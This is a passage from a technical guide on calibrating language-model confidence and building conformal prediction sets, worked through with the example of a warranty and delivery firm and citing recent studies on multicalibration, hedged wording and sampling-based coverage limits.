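Each map removed more than half of the error, and the choice of signal mattered more than the choice of map. Temperature scaling performed worst with every signal, probably because it lacks the offset $b$. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found it the best map for image classifiers. On one 110-layer network, it reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, while histogram binning reduced it to 2.7%. But they had the network's raw scores for all 100 classes.

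### The ranking stays the same

The correction brings the ECE of the delivery answers to zero on this sample but leaves AUROC at about 0.595. Before the correction, every answer has a confidence of either 95% or 70%. A right answer has 95% with probability 6/7, and a wrong one with probability 2/3. If we pair a random right answer with a random wrong one, the right answer has the higher confidence in 6/7 × 1/3 = 28.6% of pairs and ties in 61.9%. Counting ties as half gives 0.595. The correction changes the two confidences to 75% and 50% but keeps their order, so the result is the same.

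The same holds for any strictly increasing map $m$. Since $m(p_i) > m(p_j)$ exactly when $p_i > p_j$, every comparison between a right and a wrong answer has the same result as before. This is why the correction that Hayes and colleagues tested improved calibration but not AUROC. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) saw a similar pattern in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*. Computing confidence from only the meaningful tokens of a model's output improved calibration but hardly changed AUROC. If the firm delivers only its most confident 60% of answers, a strictly increasing map can't change which answers those are or how many of them are wrong.

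Temperature scaling is strictly increasing, and so is Platt scaling when $a$ is positive. Isotonic regression can create ties, and histogram binning can reverse the order of two bins if the higher one has lower accuracy. Either can shift AUROC a little, but with small bins the shift may be noise. *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) mentions a strictly increasing variant of isotonic regression, which avoids ties.

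A correction can still change what the firm should do. Suppose again that a wrong answer costs €40 and a check costs €5, so checking is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 12.5%. With the raw figures, the firm checks only the 200 answers marked 70%. It pays €1,000 for those checks and €8,000 for the 200 wrong answers among the other 800, or €9,000 in total. The corrected figures put the chance of error at 25% and 50%, so the firm checks everything and pays €5,000. Marking every answer 70% would have led to the same decision, so the saving comes entirely from knowing the true overall error rate, not from distinguishing between answers.

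### What moves in the Brier score

The split of the Brier score into calibration, resolution and uncertainty shows exactly what the map changes. Write $F$ for the stated confidence and $Y$ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out the split in two steps. The squared error first divides into a gap between confidence and accuracy, and the variation in outcomes that remains among answers with the same confidence:

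$$E[(F-Y)^2] = E\bigl[(F - E[Y \mid F])^2\bigr] + E[\text{Var}(Y \mid F)]$$

The law of total variance then gives $E[\text{Var}(Y \mid F)] = \text{Var}(Y) - \text{Var}(E[Y \mid F])$. For answers grouped by confidence, with $n_k$ answers at confidence $p_k$, accuracy $a_k$ in each group and $\bar a$ overall, the result is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

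The overall accuracy $\bar a$ is the *base rate*, 70% for the deliveries.

| Confidence on the delivery answers | Calibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 95% and 70% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.595 |
| Corrected: 75% and 50% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.595 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The map changes only the calibration term. It gives each group a new label but doesn't move any answer from one group to the other, so the accuracies $a_k$, and therefore the resolution, stay the same. Merging groups can lower the resolution, and no map of a single score can raise it.

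The uncertainty term is the Brier score of a forecast that always states the base rate. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) therefore calls a forecast useful only if its resolution exceeds its calibration term. The raw delivery figures fail this test because their resolution is 0.01 and their calibration term is 0.04. The corrected figures pass by only 0.01 because the model's confidence contains little information about which delivery answers are right.

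*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) derives such a split for every strictly proper score, not just the Brier score. A score is strictly proper if a forecaster does best, on average, only by stating its true belief. The log loss is also strictly proper.

### What a finite calibration set can guarantee

Binning produces an ECE of zero by construction on the answers used to fit the map, so that result doesn't show how well the map works on new ones. The firm needs to know how close 75% and 50% are to the accuracy on new delivery questions. Ideally it would have a *distribution-free* guarantee, which holds whatever the relationship between scores and right answers. The guarantees below assume only that calibration and live cases are independent draws from the same source, which is somewhat stronger than exchangeability.

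No such guarantee exists for Platt or temperature scaling in general. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proved that a method whose maps are one-to-one can't ensure, for every score and every distribution, that its calibration error shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows. When scores vary continuously, a score such as 0.8137 may occur only once, and a single right or wrong answer is almost no evidence of the accuracy at that score. Nearby scores help only if accuracy changes smoothly with the score, which is an assumption about the distribution.

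Measuring the error is just as hard, because averaging within bins can hide it. Suppose that within each bin a model is far too confident at half of the scores and far too cautious at the other half. The averages match, so the measured error is zero. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, showed that the true error in such a case can be at least 0.49, however the bins are drawn. They also found a milder version in an image classifier corrected with Platt scaling. Its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 when measured with 15 bins, but they found with finer bins that it was at least twice that.

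Stated percentages largely avoid this problem because models tend to reuse a few round numbers. If 800 answers have a stated confidence of exactly 95%, the firm can check calibration at that level by counting how many are right. However, this clustering also makes stated confidence poor at ranking answers.

Binning turns a continuous score into a similar case. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, analysed $B$ bins that hold equal numbers of the $n$ checked answers. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the corrected value in every bin is within $\varepsilon$ of the true accuracy there, where

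$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B \rfloor - 1)}}.$$

A single bin needs about 150 labels for its estimate to be within 10 percentage points of the true rate with 90% probability. Ten bins need about 2,900 labels, or 290 each, for all of their estimates to be that close. The requirement grows with the square of the precision, so getting ten bins within 5 points takes about 10,600. Gupta and Ramdas suggest five bins for 1,000 labels, ten for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000.

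These numbers are conservative because they must hold even for the worst-case distribution. Gupta and Ramdas tested a weaker requirement on a dataset of credit defaults, that a new case should fall in an accurate bin 90% of the time. In theory, meeting this requirement with ten bins takes 1,500 labels, but 500 were enough in their test.

The firm's two delivery groups differ in size, so their margins of error differ too. By the same inequality, there is a 90% probability that the corrected 75% is within about 5 points of the true rate and the corrected 50% is within about 10. The firm can be confident that answers marked 95% are right less often than that, but it can't tell whether answers marked 70% are right 45% or 55% of the time.

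For continuous scores, Kumar and colleagues propose a compromise between Platt scaling and histogram binning. The deployer fits a Platt curve on one part of the data, uses another part to draw the bins, and replaces each score with the average value of the curve in its bin. The number of labels needed then grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2 + B$, compared with about $B/\varepsilon^2$ for histogram binning. The method assumes that some Platt curve fits well, because the result can be only about as good as the best such curve. Gupta and colleagues point out that for some distributions every such curve is bad.

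### Maps that use more than the score

The simplest way to raise the resolution is to take the kind of question into account. Suppose the delivery answers split as follows.

| Orders | Marked 95% | Marked 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 450 of 500 right (90%) | 70 of 100 right (70%) |
| International | 150 of 300 right (50%) | 30 of 100 right (30%) |

A corrected confidence of 75% is accurate on average, but 15 points too low for domestic orders and 25 points too high for international ones. With a separate map for each group, a domestic answer that the model marked 70% ranks above an international answer that it marked 95%. AUROC rises from 0.595 to 0.776. The Brier score falls from 0.20 to 0.162, entirely because resolution rises from 0.010 to 0.048.

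Separate maps need more labels. With four cells to estimate, the margin of error for a cell of 100 answers is about 15 points. *Few-shot recalibration* tries to avoid the need for more labels by predicting a map for a new group from a few of its questions.

Groups can also overlap. A question might be about an international order, mention customs and come from a business customer, and fitting a map for every combination would soon leave cells with no answers in them. *Multicalibration* asks for something more modest, that confidence should match accuracy within each group taken singly, at each level of confidence. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, define the bias of a confidence function $f$ at level $p$ in group $g$ as

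$$\Delta_{p,g} = E[\,Y - f(X) \mid f(X) = p,\; g(X) = 1\,],$$

where $g(X) = 1$ means that the question and answer $X$ belong to the group. The function is $\alpha$-approximately multicalibrated if, for every group, the average of $\Delta_{p,g}^2$ over the group's answers is below $\alpha / P(g(X)=1)$. Small groups therefore get a looser limit.

The standard algorithm rounds all scores to a grid, then finds the combination of group and score level with the largest squared bias, weighted by the share of answers affected. It shifts the scores of those answers by their bias and repeats until every group is within the limit. This takes fewer than $4/\alpha^2$ rounds, and each shift reduces the squared error on the fitting data, apart from small losses to rounding.

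A deployer can group prompts without access to the model's weights. Detommaso and colleagues clustered questions by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and also had the language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt. The firm could ask, "Does this message mention customs?" and group messages by the answer.

The main danger is overfitting. When a combination of group and level contains only a few checked answers, the algorithm will fit its correction to random variation in them. Detommaso and colleagues reduced this risk by correcting everything in the group at or below a level, which gives larger sets. *MCGrad* (2025) lists reasons why practitioners may not deploy multicalibration, including the risk of making predictions worse, the need to specify groups, and the difficulty of handling many of them.

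Finer groups bring confidence closer to the true probability for each question. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), which refines a verifier's scores, notes that if every case had its own group, a multicalibrated score would be the best possible predictor. But one answer per group is too little data to estimate that score, so the number of labels limits how finely a deployer can divide the cases.

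Multicalibration can change verdicts as well as rankings. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to a judge's confidence that one of two replies is better. If the correction lowers that confidence from 60% to 45%, the preference flips. The judge becomes more accurate when the confidence gained on flipped decisions outweighs the remaining calibration error. The method uses a numerical representation of the input, so it can correct some biases for which nobody has defined groups.

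With 1,000 labels, a small classifier is often the easier option. The firm can extend Platt scaling to several inputs:

$$q = \sigma\Bigl(b + a_1\,\text{logit}(p) + a_2 s + a_3 j + \sum_g \lambda_g\, g(X)\Bigr)$$

Here $p$ is the stated confidence, $s$ the agreement among samples, $j$ a judge's verdict and $g(X)$ the group indicators. The model is ordinary logistic regression. Detommaso and colleagues show that including a group's indicator makes the group's average confidence equal its accuracy, even when groups overlap. This equality holds on the fitting data and only for the group's average, whereas multicalibration requires it at each level of confidence.

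A classifier of this kind can raise AUROC if its inputs contain new information, but every input adds a parameter to fit. Guo and colleagues also used 5,000 images to fit a map with a full matrix of weights, which has 10,100 parameters for 100 classes. On the network where temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, this map raised ECE to 25.5%. The firm should start with a few inputs and keep an extra one only if it improves the Brier score on answers held out from fitting.

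### Putting the number into words

A customer who reads "Your parcel will arrive on Friday" doesn't see that the answer has a 75% probability of being correct. The firm can print that number beside the answer or change the wording to reflect it.

Yeh and colleagues automated the rewording. Their system estimates a confidence for the original answer and corrects it with Platt scaling. It then searches a list of hedging phrases, from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt", for the five whose confidence ratings best match the corrected value. Those ratings came from three small language models, with up to 180 ratings per phrase. Another model then rewrites the answer, using the five phrases as a guide. None of these steps requires the original model's weights, and a deployer without token probabilities can use agreement as the signal.

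They fitted the map on the first 30% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The datasets were MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Averaged over the 15 model-dataset pairs, the original wording had a calibration error of 0.297. Telling the model to hedge when uncertain reduced it only to 0.279, while rewriting based on corrected agreement reduced it to 0.146. The corrected agreement score itself had an error of 0.060, so turning the score into words caused much of the remaining error.

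Rewriting made the wording noticeably better at ranking answers only when the signal came from a source other than the wording itself. On MMLU, the wording's AUROC rose from 0.513 to 0.636 when agreement guided the rewriting, but only to 0.533 when the wording's own confidence did. Using the wording's own confidence on the other two datasets lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.498 to 0.488 and from 0.610 to 0.600. Ranking invariance predicts this, since Platt scaling added no information that could tell right answers from wrong ones.

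A map helped less when it was fitted on a different dataset. With agreement as the signal, a map fitted on SQuAD 2.0 reduced the error on that dataset by 59%, but one fitted on MMLU reduced it by only 31%. The MMLU map corrected too little because agreement overstated accuracy by only 18 points on MMLU, but by 33 points on SQuAD 2.0.

The same three language models that rated the phrases also stood in for human readers in these tests. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.85 with people's on a separate benchmark, which is good but doesn't show how the firm's customers would read a hedge. The rewriting can also change what the firm promises. If "the warranty covers the pump" becomes "the warranty probably covers the pump", a customer may pay for a repair that the firm owes them.

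## How can a set of answers be guaranteed to contain a correct one?

With a corrected probability, the warranty firm knows how far to trust a single answer. Conformal prediction replaces that answer with a prediction set, a list of answers meant to contain a correct one. To build the set, the deployer needs a *nonconformity score*, a number that is higher the worse a candidate answer fits the question. Any scoring rule works, such as one minus the share of samples that gave the answer.

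### The split conformal theorem

In *split* conformal prediction, the deployer calibrates on questions that it did not use to design the score. It takes $n$ such questions and computes $S_i = s(X_i, Y_i)$, the score of the correct answer $Y_i$ to each question $X_i$. It then chooses an error target $\alpha$ and takes as its threshold $\hat q$ the $k$-th smallest of these scores, where

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

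The prediction set for a new question $x$ contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\,\}.$$

If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every possible answer. At a 10% error target, this happens when there are fewer than nine calibration questions.

The theorem, in the form that Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2024) give in *Conformal Language Modeling*, assumes that the $n$ calibration questions and the new one are exchangeable and that the score is fixed in advance. Then

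$$P\bigl(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\bigr) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The set contains the correct answer exactly when that answer's score, $S_{n+1}$, is at most $\hat q$, the $k$-th smallest calibration score. Suppose no two scores are equal, and rank all $n+1$ from smallest to largest. If $S_{n+1}$ has rank $k$ or lower, at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it, so $\hat q$ lies above it and the set contains the correct answer. If its rank is higher than $k$, at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it, so $\hat q$ does too and the set misses the answer. Exchangeability makes every rank equally probable, so the set contains the correct answer with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. Ties can only raise this probability, because an answer that scores exactly $\hat q$ is in the set.

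The proof doesn't depend on the language model or on the quality of the score. A bad score makes the sets larger but doesn't lower their coverage. If the firm scored three possible answers with random numbers, each would enter the set about 90% of the time, and the sets would contain an average of 2.7 answers.

### What 500 calibration questions give

If the firm calibrates on 500 of its 1,000 warranty questions and accepts a 10% error rate, then $k = \lceil 0.9 \times 501 \rceil = \lceil 450.9 \rceil = 451$, so the threshold is the 451st smallest score.

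The recipe is easy to follow when the possible answers form a short list, here "covered", "not covered" and "depends on registration". The firm draws ten samples per question and scores each answer as one minus its share of the samples. Suppose 440 of the 500 correct answers score 0.7 or less and another 30 score exactly 0.8. The 451st smallest score is then 0.8, so each prediction set consists of the answers that appear in at least two of the ten samples. For the dishwasher pump, seven samples are "covered", two are "not covered" and one is "depends on registration". Their scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, so the set is {covered, not covered}.

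The 90% is an average over new questions and over the calibration sets that the firm might have drawn. The firm has only one calibration set, and its luck in drawing it affects every later customer. If the questions are independent draws and the score varies continuously, the size of this effect is known exactly. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a correct answer scores $t$ or less. Once the firm has its threshold, its coverage on new questions is $F(\hat q)$. The values $F(S_i)$ are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so $F(\hat q)$ is the 451st smallest of 500 independent uniform numbers. That quantity follows a Beta distribution:

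$$F(\hat q) \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k) = \text{Beta}(451,\, 50).$$

Across possible calibration sets, the firm's coverage has a mean of 451/501, or 90.0%, and a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets would give a coverage between 87% and 92.5%, and 48% would give less than 90%. With only 100 calibration questions, the standard deviation would be 3.0 points.

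A firm that wants more assurance can use a higher threshold. If it uses the 462nd smallest score instead of the 451st, it can be 95% sure that its coverage is at least 90%, but its sets will be longer.

### Why free text breaks the recipe

The recipe needs no changes for multiple-choice questions, and researchers still use it there. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) used seven such benchmarks with six options per question. They averaged the score over several paraphrases of each question and reported sets up to two to four times smaller than those from raw probabilities. The main version of their method requires access to the model's internal activity, so it can't be used through an API that only returns outputs. Even the largest possible set in their experiments has only six options, which is short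 enough for a person to read.

A warranty model that writes its replies freely has no such list. The set $C(x)$ is drawn from all possible texts, which are too many to score, so the deployer can score only the replies that the model has produced. The correct answer to a free-text question can also be worded in many ways.

The deployer can resolve the second difficulty by defining an *admission function* $A$, which marks each reply as acceptable (1) or not (0), and requiring only that the set contain at least one acceptable reply. The admission function can be a program, a judge model or the firm's staff. Grouping samples by meaning, as for semantic entropy, keeps the set from filling up with paraphrases.

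If a program judges whether replies are correct, it should err on the strict side. Quach and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds if the program rejects some good replies, provided that it never accepts a bad one. Such a program overstates the error rate during calibration, which makes the sets larger than necessary. A lenient program understates the error rate, so the sets will be too small and customers will get more sets without a correct answer than the firm planned for.

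The first difficulty, that the deployer sees only sampled replies, is harder to remove. Researchers have calibrated the sampling, built scores from a few dozen samples, measured how often sampling fails, and added a label for all answers missing from the samples.

### Calibrating when to stop sampling

Conformal Language Modeling, the method of Quach and colleagues, builds the set one reply at a time. The deployer samples a reply and discards it if its estimated quality is below a threshold $\lambda_2$, or if it overlaps with a reply already in the set by more than $\lambda_1$. Otherwise the reply joins the set. The deployer then computes a confidence score for the set and stops once the score reaches $\lambda_3$. Sampling also stops at a maximum number of samples, 20 in their experiments, even if the score has not reached $\lambda_3$.

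They calibrate all three thresholds together. For each candidate combination, they count the calibration questions for which the resulting set contains no acceptable reply. They then test the hypothesis that the true error rate exceeds the target $\varepsilon$, and keep only the combinations where they can reject it. With 500 questions, a 10% target and a 5% significance level, a combination passes if at most 38 questions have no acceptable reply in their sets. Testing many combinations would let some pass by chance, so they rank the combinations beforehand on separate data, test them in that order and stop at the first that fails.

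This gives a different guarantee from the theorem:

$$P\Bigl(P\bigl(\exists\, y \in C(X) : A(y) = 1 \mid \text{calibration data}\bigr) \ge 1-\varepsilon\Bigr) \ge 1-\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.05$, coverage falls below the target for at most 5% of calibration sets, compared with 48% when the threshold is the 451st smallest score. The limit of 38 failures in 500 corresponds to the firm's stricter threshold, the 462nd smallest score. The guarantee also requires independent draws from one fixed distribution, so it does not apply to successive messages in the same conversation.

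These experiments estimate a reply's quality by its likelihood under the model, adjusted for length, which most deployers can no longer obtain. One variant needs no likelihoods and stops after a calibrated number of samples. On trivia questions with LLaMA-13B, a 2023 model, the best likelihood-based variants produced sets less than half as large as this variant's, averaged over the achievable error targets. A deployer could replace the likelihood with a judge's rating, since the proof holds for any score that doesn't depend on the calibration data, but the size of the sets would then depend on the judge.

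Because the method draws at most 20 samples, its error rate cannot be lower than the rate at which all 20 fail. If the firm sets a lower target, no combination passes the test and the procedure returns nothing.

### Scores from a few dozen samples

Su, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *API Is Enough*, designed a conformal method for models that return only text. The obvious substitute for a token probability is the share of samples that give an answer, but they show that estimating a probability this way is expensive. To be within a margin $\epsilon$ with 95% confidence, whatever the true probability, takes

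$$m \ge \left(\frac{1.96}{2\epsilon}\right)^2$$

samples. For a margin of one percentage point, that is 98², or 9,604. At $0.064 per call, the price used above for Claude Fable 5.2, a single question would cost about $615.

Conformal prediction uses only the order of the scores, so they don't need to be accurate probabilities. Su and colleagues therefore rank answers by how often each appears in a few dozen samples. With so few samples, many answers tie, and ties make the sets longer. In the firm's example, 30 correct answers tied at a score of 0.8. The threshold had to admit all 30 to reach the 451st correct answer, so the sets covered 470 of the 500 calibration questions, or 94%, when the target was 90%.

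Their method, LofreeCP (short for "logit-free conformal prediction"), breaks ties with two further signals:

$$s(x,y) = -\,\text{freq}(y) + \lambda_1 H(x) - \lambda_2\, \text{sim}(y, y_{\text{top}}).$$

Here $H(x)$ is the entropy of the samples, divided by the logarithm of their number. It helps distinguish between answers to different questions, because an answer with 30% of the samples is less credible when the other 70% are scattered. The last term measures how similar in meaning an answer is to the most frequent one, which helps distinguish between answers to the same question. If two answers each appear once, the one closer in meaning to the most frequent answer gets the lower score. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ come from a separate set of validation questions. In one test on trivia questions from TriviaQA, with a 20% error target, sets averaged almost 6.5 answers using frequency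 alone and 4.27 using all three signals.

The main comparison used Llama-2-13B, an open model whose token probabilities were available to the competing methods. The table gives the average number of answers per set in those 2024 results.

| Questions and error target | LofreeCP (text only) | Conformal Language Modeling | Split conformal with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 20% | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.25 |
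| TriviaQA, 30% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| WebQuestions, 35% | 5.33 | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| WebQuestions, 40% | 2.68 | 2.86 | 3.01 |
| WebQuestions, 50% | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.39 |

All three methods met their targets. LofreeCP had the smallest answer sets except at the strictest target on WebQuestions, a dataset of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Lack of access to token probabilities therefore usually didn't make the sets larger, and when it did, the difference was small. On TriviaQA with a target error rate of 35%, the average LofreeCP set had 0.90 answers, so some sets were empty. The guarantee allows this because 35% of sets may lack a correct answer, but a deployer has to decide what to show the customer when a set is empty.

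Temperature also affected set size. The sets were smallest at 0.75 and grew at higher temperatures because the replies became more varied. Deployers can't adjust the temperature of the newest models.

The error targets in the table are high. An appliance firm would hardly accept having no correct answer in 35% of its sets, let alone 50%. Lower targets are harder to meet because the model never answers some questions correctly. Su and colleagues assign an infinite score to a calibration question when the correct answer doesn't appear among the samples. If at least 50 of the firm's 500 questions have infinite scores, the 451st smallest score is infinite too. The theorem still holds, but only for a set that contains every possible text. The firm can return only the replies it has sampled, and their coverage is below 90%.

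### The lowest error rate that sampling allows

Imagine a model that never produces a correct answer to 20% of the firm's questions and answers each of the others correctly in 70% of samples. If the firm returns all of $k$ samples, its coverage is

$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.3^k).$$

The chance that at least one sampled answer is correct is 56% with one sample, 78% with three and nearly 80% with ten. Further samples add almost nothing, and no choice of score or threshold can raise coverage above 80%.

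Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, propose measuring this limit before promising anything. The deployer draws a fixed number of samples for each calibration question and sets $l_i = 1$ if none of them is acceptable, and $l_i = 0$ otherwise. The *minimum risk level* is

$$\alpha_l = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l_i.$$

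For targets above this level, they choose the strictest threshold at which the number of failures plus one is at most $\alpha(n+1)$, where a failure is a calibration question whose set contains no acceptable answer. With 500 questions and a 10% target, this allows 49 failures and so requires 451 successes, the same number as in the split conformal theorem.

If sampling fails on 100 of the 500 questions, the minimum risk level is 100/501, or just under 20%. Li and colleagues state their guarantee for any target at or above that level, but their rule has a solution only if the target exceeds it by at least $1/(n+1)$, which here means a target of at least 101/501, or 20.2%. The difference is negligible compared with the sampling error in the minimum level, which has a 95% margin of about 3.5 percentage points.

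They tested this on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six question sets, drawing 20 samples per question. Coverage met targets no stricter than the minimum risk level but generally fell short of stricter ones. Their score includes a token-level signal that a deployer might not have. Changing the score's components noticeably changed the size of the sets but left coverage broadly the same, so a deployer can replace that signal.

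Drawing more samples lowers the limit, but with diminishing returns. *MiRD* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often all the samples for a TriviaQA question were incorrect, using a language model's entailment judgments to test correctness.

| Questions with no correct sample | 5 samples | 10 samples | 15 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 13.8% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
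| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

The smaller model couldn't support a 90% coverage target even at four times the cost, while the larger model could with five samples. Using a better model therefore helped more than drawing extra samples.

The limit depends just as much on the definition of "correct". For the same 8B model with 20 samples, Hu and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer exceeded a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the failure rate from 0.4% to 7.6%, even though the model's replies were no worse. A deployer who sees a very low minimum risk level should therefore check how the admission function defines "correct" before concluding that the model answers well.

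Some earlier methods avoid the problem by assuming it away. As Hu and colleagues point out, they either take for granted that every batch of samples contains an acceptable answer or drop the calibration questions for which it doesn't. If the firm dropped its 100 failures and calibrated for 90% coverage on the other 400 questions, the result would hold only for questions that the model can answer. New customers also ask the other kind, so overall coverage would be 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. In terms of failures,

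$$P(\text{miss}) = P(\text{no correct sample}) + P(\text{correct sample removed}),$$

which here is 20% + 8% = 28%. MiRD bounds the two parts separately and keeps all the calibration questions. To do so, it has to assume that the scores of reference answers behave like the scores of correct sampled answers, which is stronger than ordinary exchangeability.

### How far short recent models fall

In the most recent measurements, the limit is often far from 10%. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, drew 50 answers per question from three open models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters and aimed for 90% coverage on six question sets. Only two of the 18 combinations of model and question set reached that target. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

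| Question set | Correct answer among the samples | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigInst (ambiguous instructions) | 100% | 93.5% | 1.00 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81.1% | 81.1% | 1.82 |
| OpenNQ (search queries) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1.20 |
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 1.30 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 53.3% | 53.3% | 1.74 |
| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 36.7% | 36.7% | 1.77 |

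In the last five rows, coverage equals the share of questions with a correct answer among the samples, because the calibrated sets include every correct answer that the model produced.

A reader could not detect this from the set sizes. On SimpleQA, the sets contain fewer than two candidates on average, which might suggest that the model is nearly certain, but almost two-thirds of them contain no correct answer. The small sets also suggest that most of the 50 samples repeated the same one or two answers. Agreement scores fail when a model consistently repeats a wrong answer, and the prediction sets fail here for the same reason.

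A larger model from the same family did only a little better. Across all 2,104 questions, the samples included a correct answer 61.1% of the time for Qwen3-8B and 66.0% for Qwen3-32B. On SimpleQA, the 32B model reached 36.6%.

The strongest models behind APIs get many more facts right, and the warranty firm also puts the relevant terms in the prompt, so its minimum risk level may be much lower than these figures. The firm has to measure that level, and ten samples for each of 500 questions cost $320. Its staff must also do more checking than before, because whenever the delivered answer was wrong, they have to find out whether any of the other samples was right.

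### A label for everything else

A deployer who insists on a target below the minimum risk level can only meet it by adding a catch-all to the set. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) call this catch-all "everything else" in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, and it stands for all the answers that the model didn't produce. A set that contains both the sampled answers and "everything else" always includes the correct answer, but it excludes nothing, so a customer who reads "covered, not covered, or something else" learns nothing about the pump.

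The aim is then to use the catch-all as rarely as possible. Their method, Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle, relies on the *missing mass*, the probability that the correct answer is not among the samples so far. If the samples came from the same distribution as the correct answers, the deployer could estimate it with a formula from the 1950s. The *Good-Turing estimate* divides the number of answers that appeared exactly once, $N_1$, by the number of samples, $t$:

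$$\hat\theta = \frac{N_1}{t}.$$

If many answers have appeared only once, there are probably others that have not appeared yet. For ten replies in clusters of six, three and one, the estimated chance that the next reply gives a new answer is 1/10. For clusters of six, one, one, one and one, it is 4/10.

A related formula determines when to stop sampling. Noorani and colleagues estimate that one more sample will reduce the missing mass by $2N_2/t^2$, where $N_2$ is the number of answers that appeared exactly twice. For the dishwasher question, with its split of seven, two and one, this is 2/100, or two percentage points. The deployer keeps sampling a question until the expected reduction falls below a cutoff, chosen so that the average number of samples fits the budget. Questions that keep producing new answers get more samples than questions on which the model repeats itself. The estimate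 is unreliable with very few samples. If the first three replies all differ, $N_2$ is zero and the formula wrongly predicts no benefit from a fourth.

The catch-all is a last resort because its nonconformity score is never lower than that of a sampled answer. A sampled answer scores one minus its estimated probability, which is at most 1. The catch-all scores $2 - \hat\theta$, where $\hat\theta$ is the estimated missing mass, so it scores at least 1. If the correct answer is among the samples for more than 90% of the calibration questions, a 90% target gives a threshold of at most 1, and practically no set includes the catch-all. Otherwise the threshold rises above 1. At a threshold of 1.7, for example, the catch-all is added to every set with an estimated missing mass of at least 0.3. This includes the set for the question with clusters of six, one, one, one and one, but not the set for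 the question with clusters of six, three and one.

Coverage holds even though a language model's samples don't follow the distribution of correct answers, because the split conformal theorem holds for any score and "everything else" counts as the correct answer whenever the samples miss it. A poor estimate of the missing mass only means that the sets include "everything else" more often.

Noorani and colleagues compared three methods on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), questions about dates, and naming shapes from drawing instructions. They used two models from before 2025, Mixtral 8x7B for the arithmetic and Llama 3 8B for the rest. They added the catch-all to the two competing methods, which don't normally have one. The table gives the share of sets that contained the catch-all at a 90% coverage target.

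| Task | Query Oracle | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0% | 54% | 10% |
| Dates | 72% | 63% | 92% |
| Shapes | 76% | 77% | 93% |

SCOPE-Gen is a later variant of Conformal Language Modeling that requires checking fewer answers. Conformal Language Modeling's 63% on dates isn't really an improvement, because its coverage was only 84%.

The method can work well when the model usually finds the answer, as on arithmetic, where no set included the catch-all at a 90% target. Raising that target to 97% put the catch-all in 48% of the sets. On dates, lowering the target to 80% reduced the catch-all's share from 72% to 47%, and it fell further to 25% at a 70% target and 6% at 60%. On a task like this, a deployer who keeps the same model must accept lower coverage to get informative sets.

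Some of this is unavoidable. Suppose again that sampling fails on 20% of questions and the firm wants 90% coverage. Even if the firm knew which questions those were, it would need the catch-all on half of them, or 10% of all questions. If it could not identify them and added the catch-all to a random share $r$ of all sets, coverage would be $0.8 + 0.2r$, so it would need $r = 0.5$. Half of its customers would then get an uninformative set, including many whose questions the model had answered correctly.

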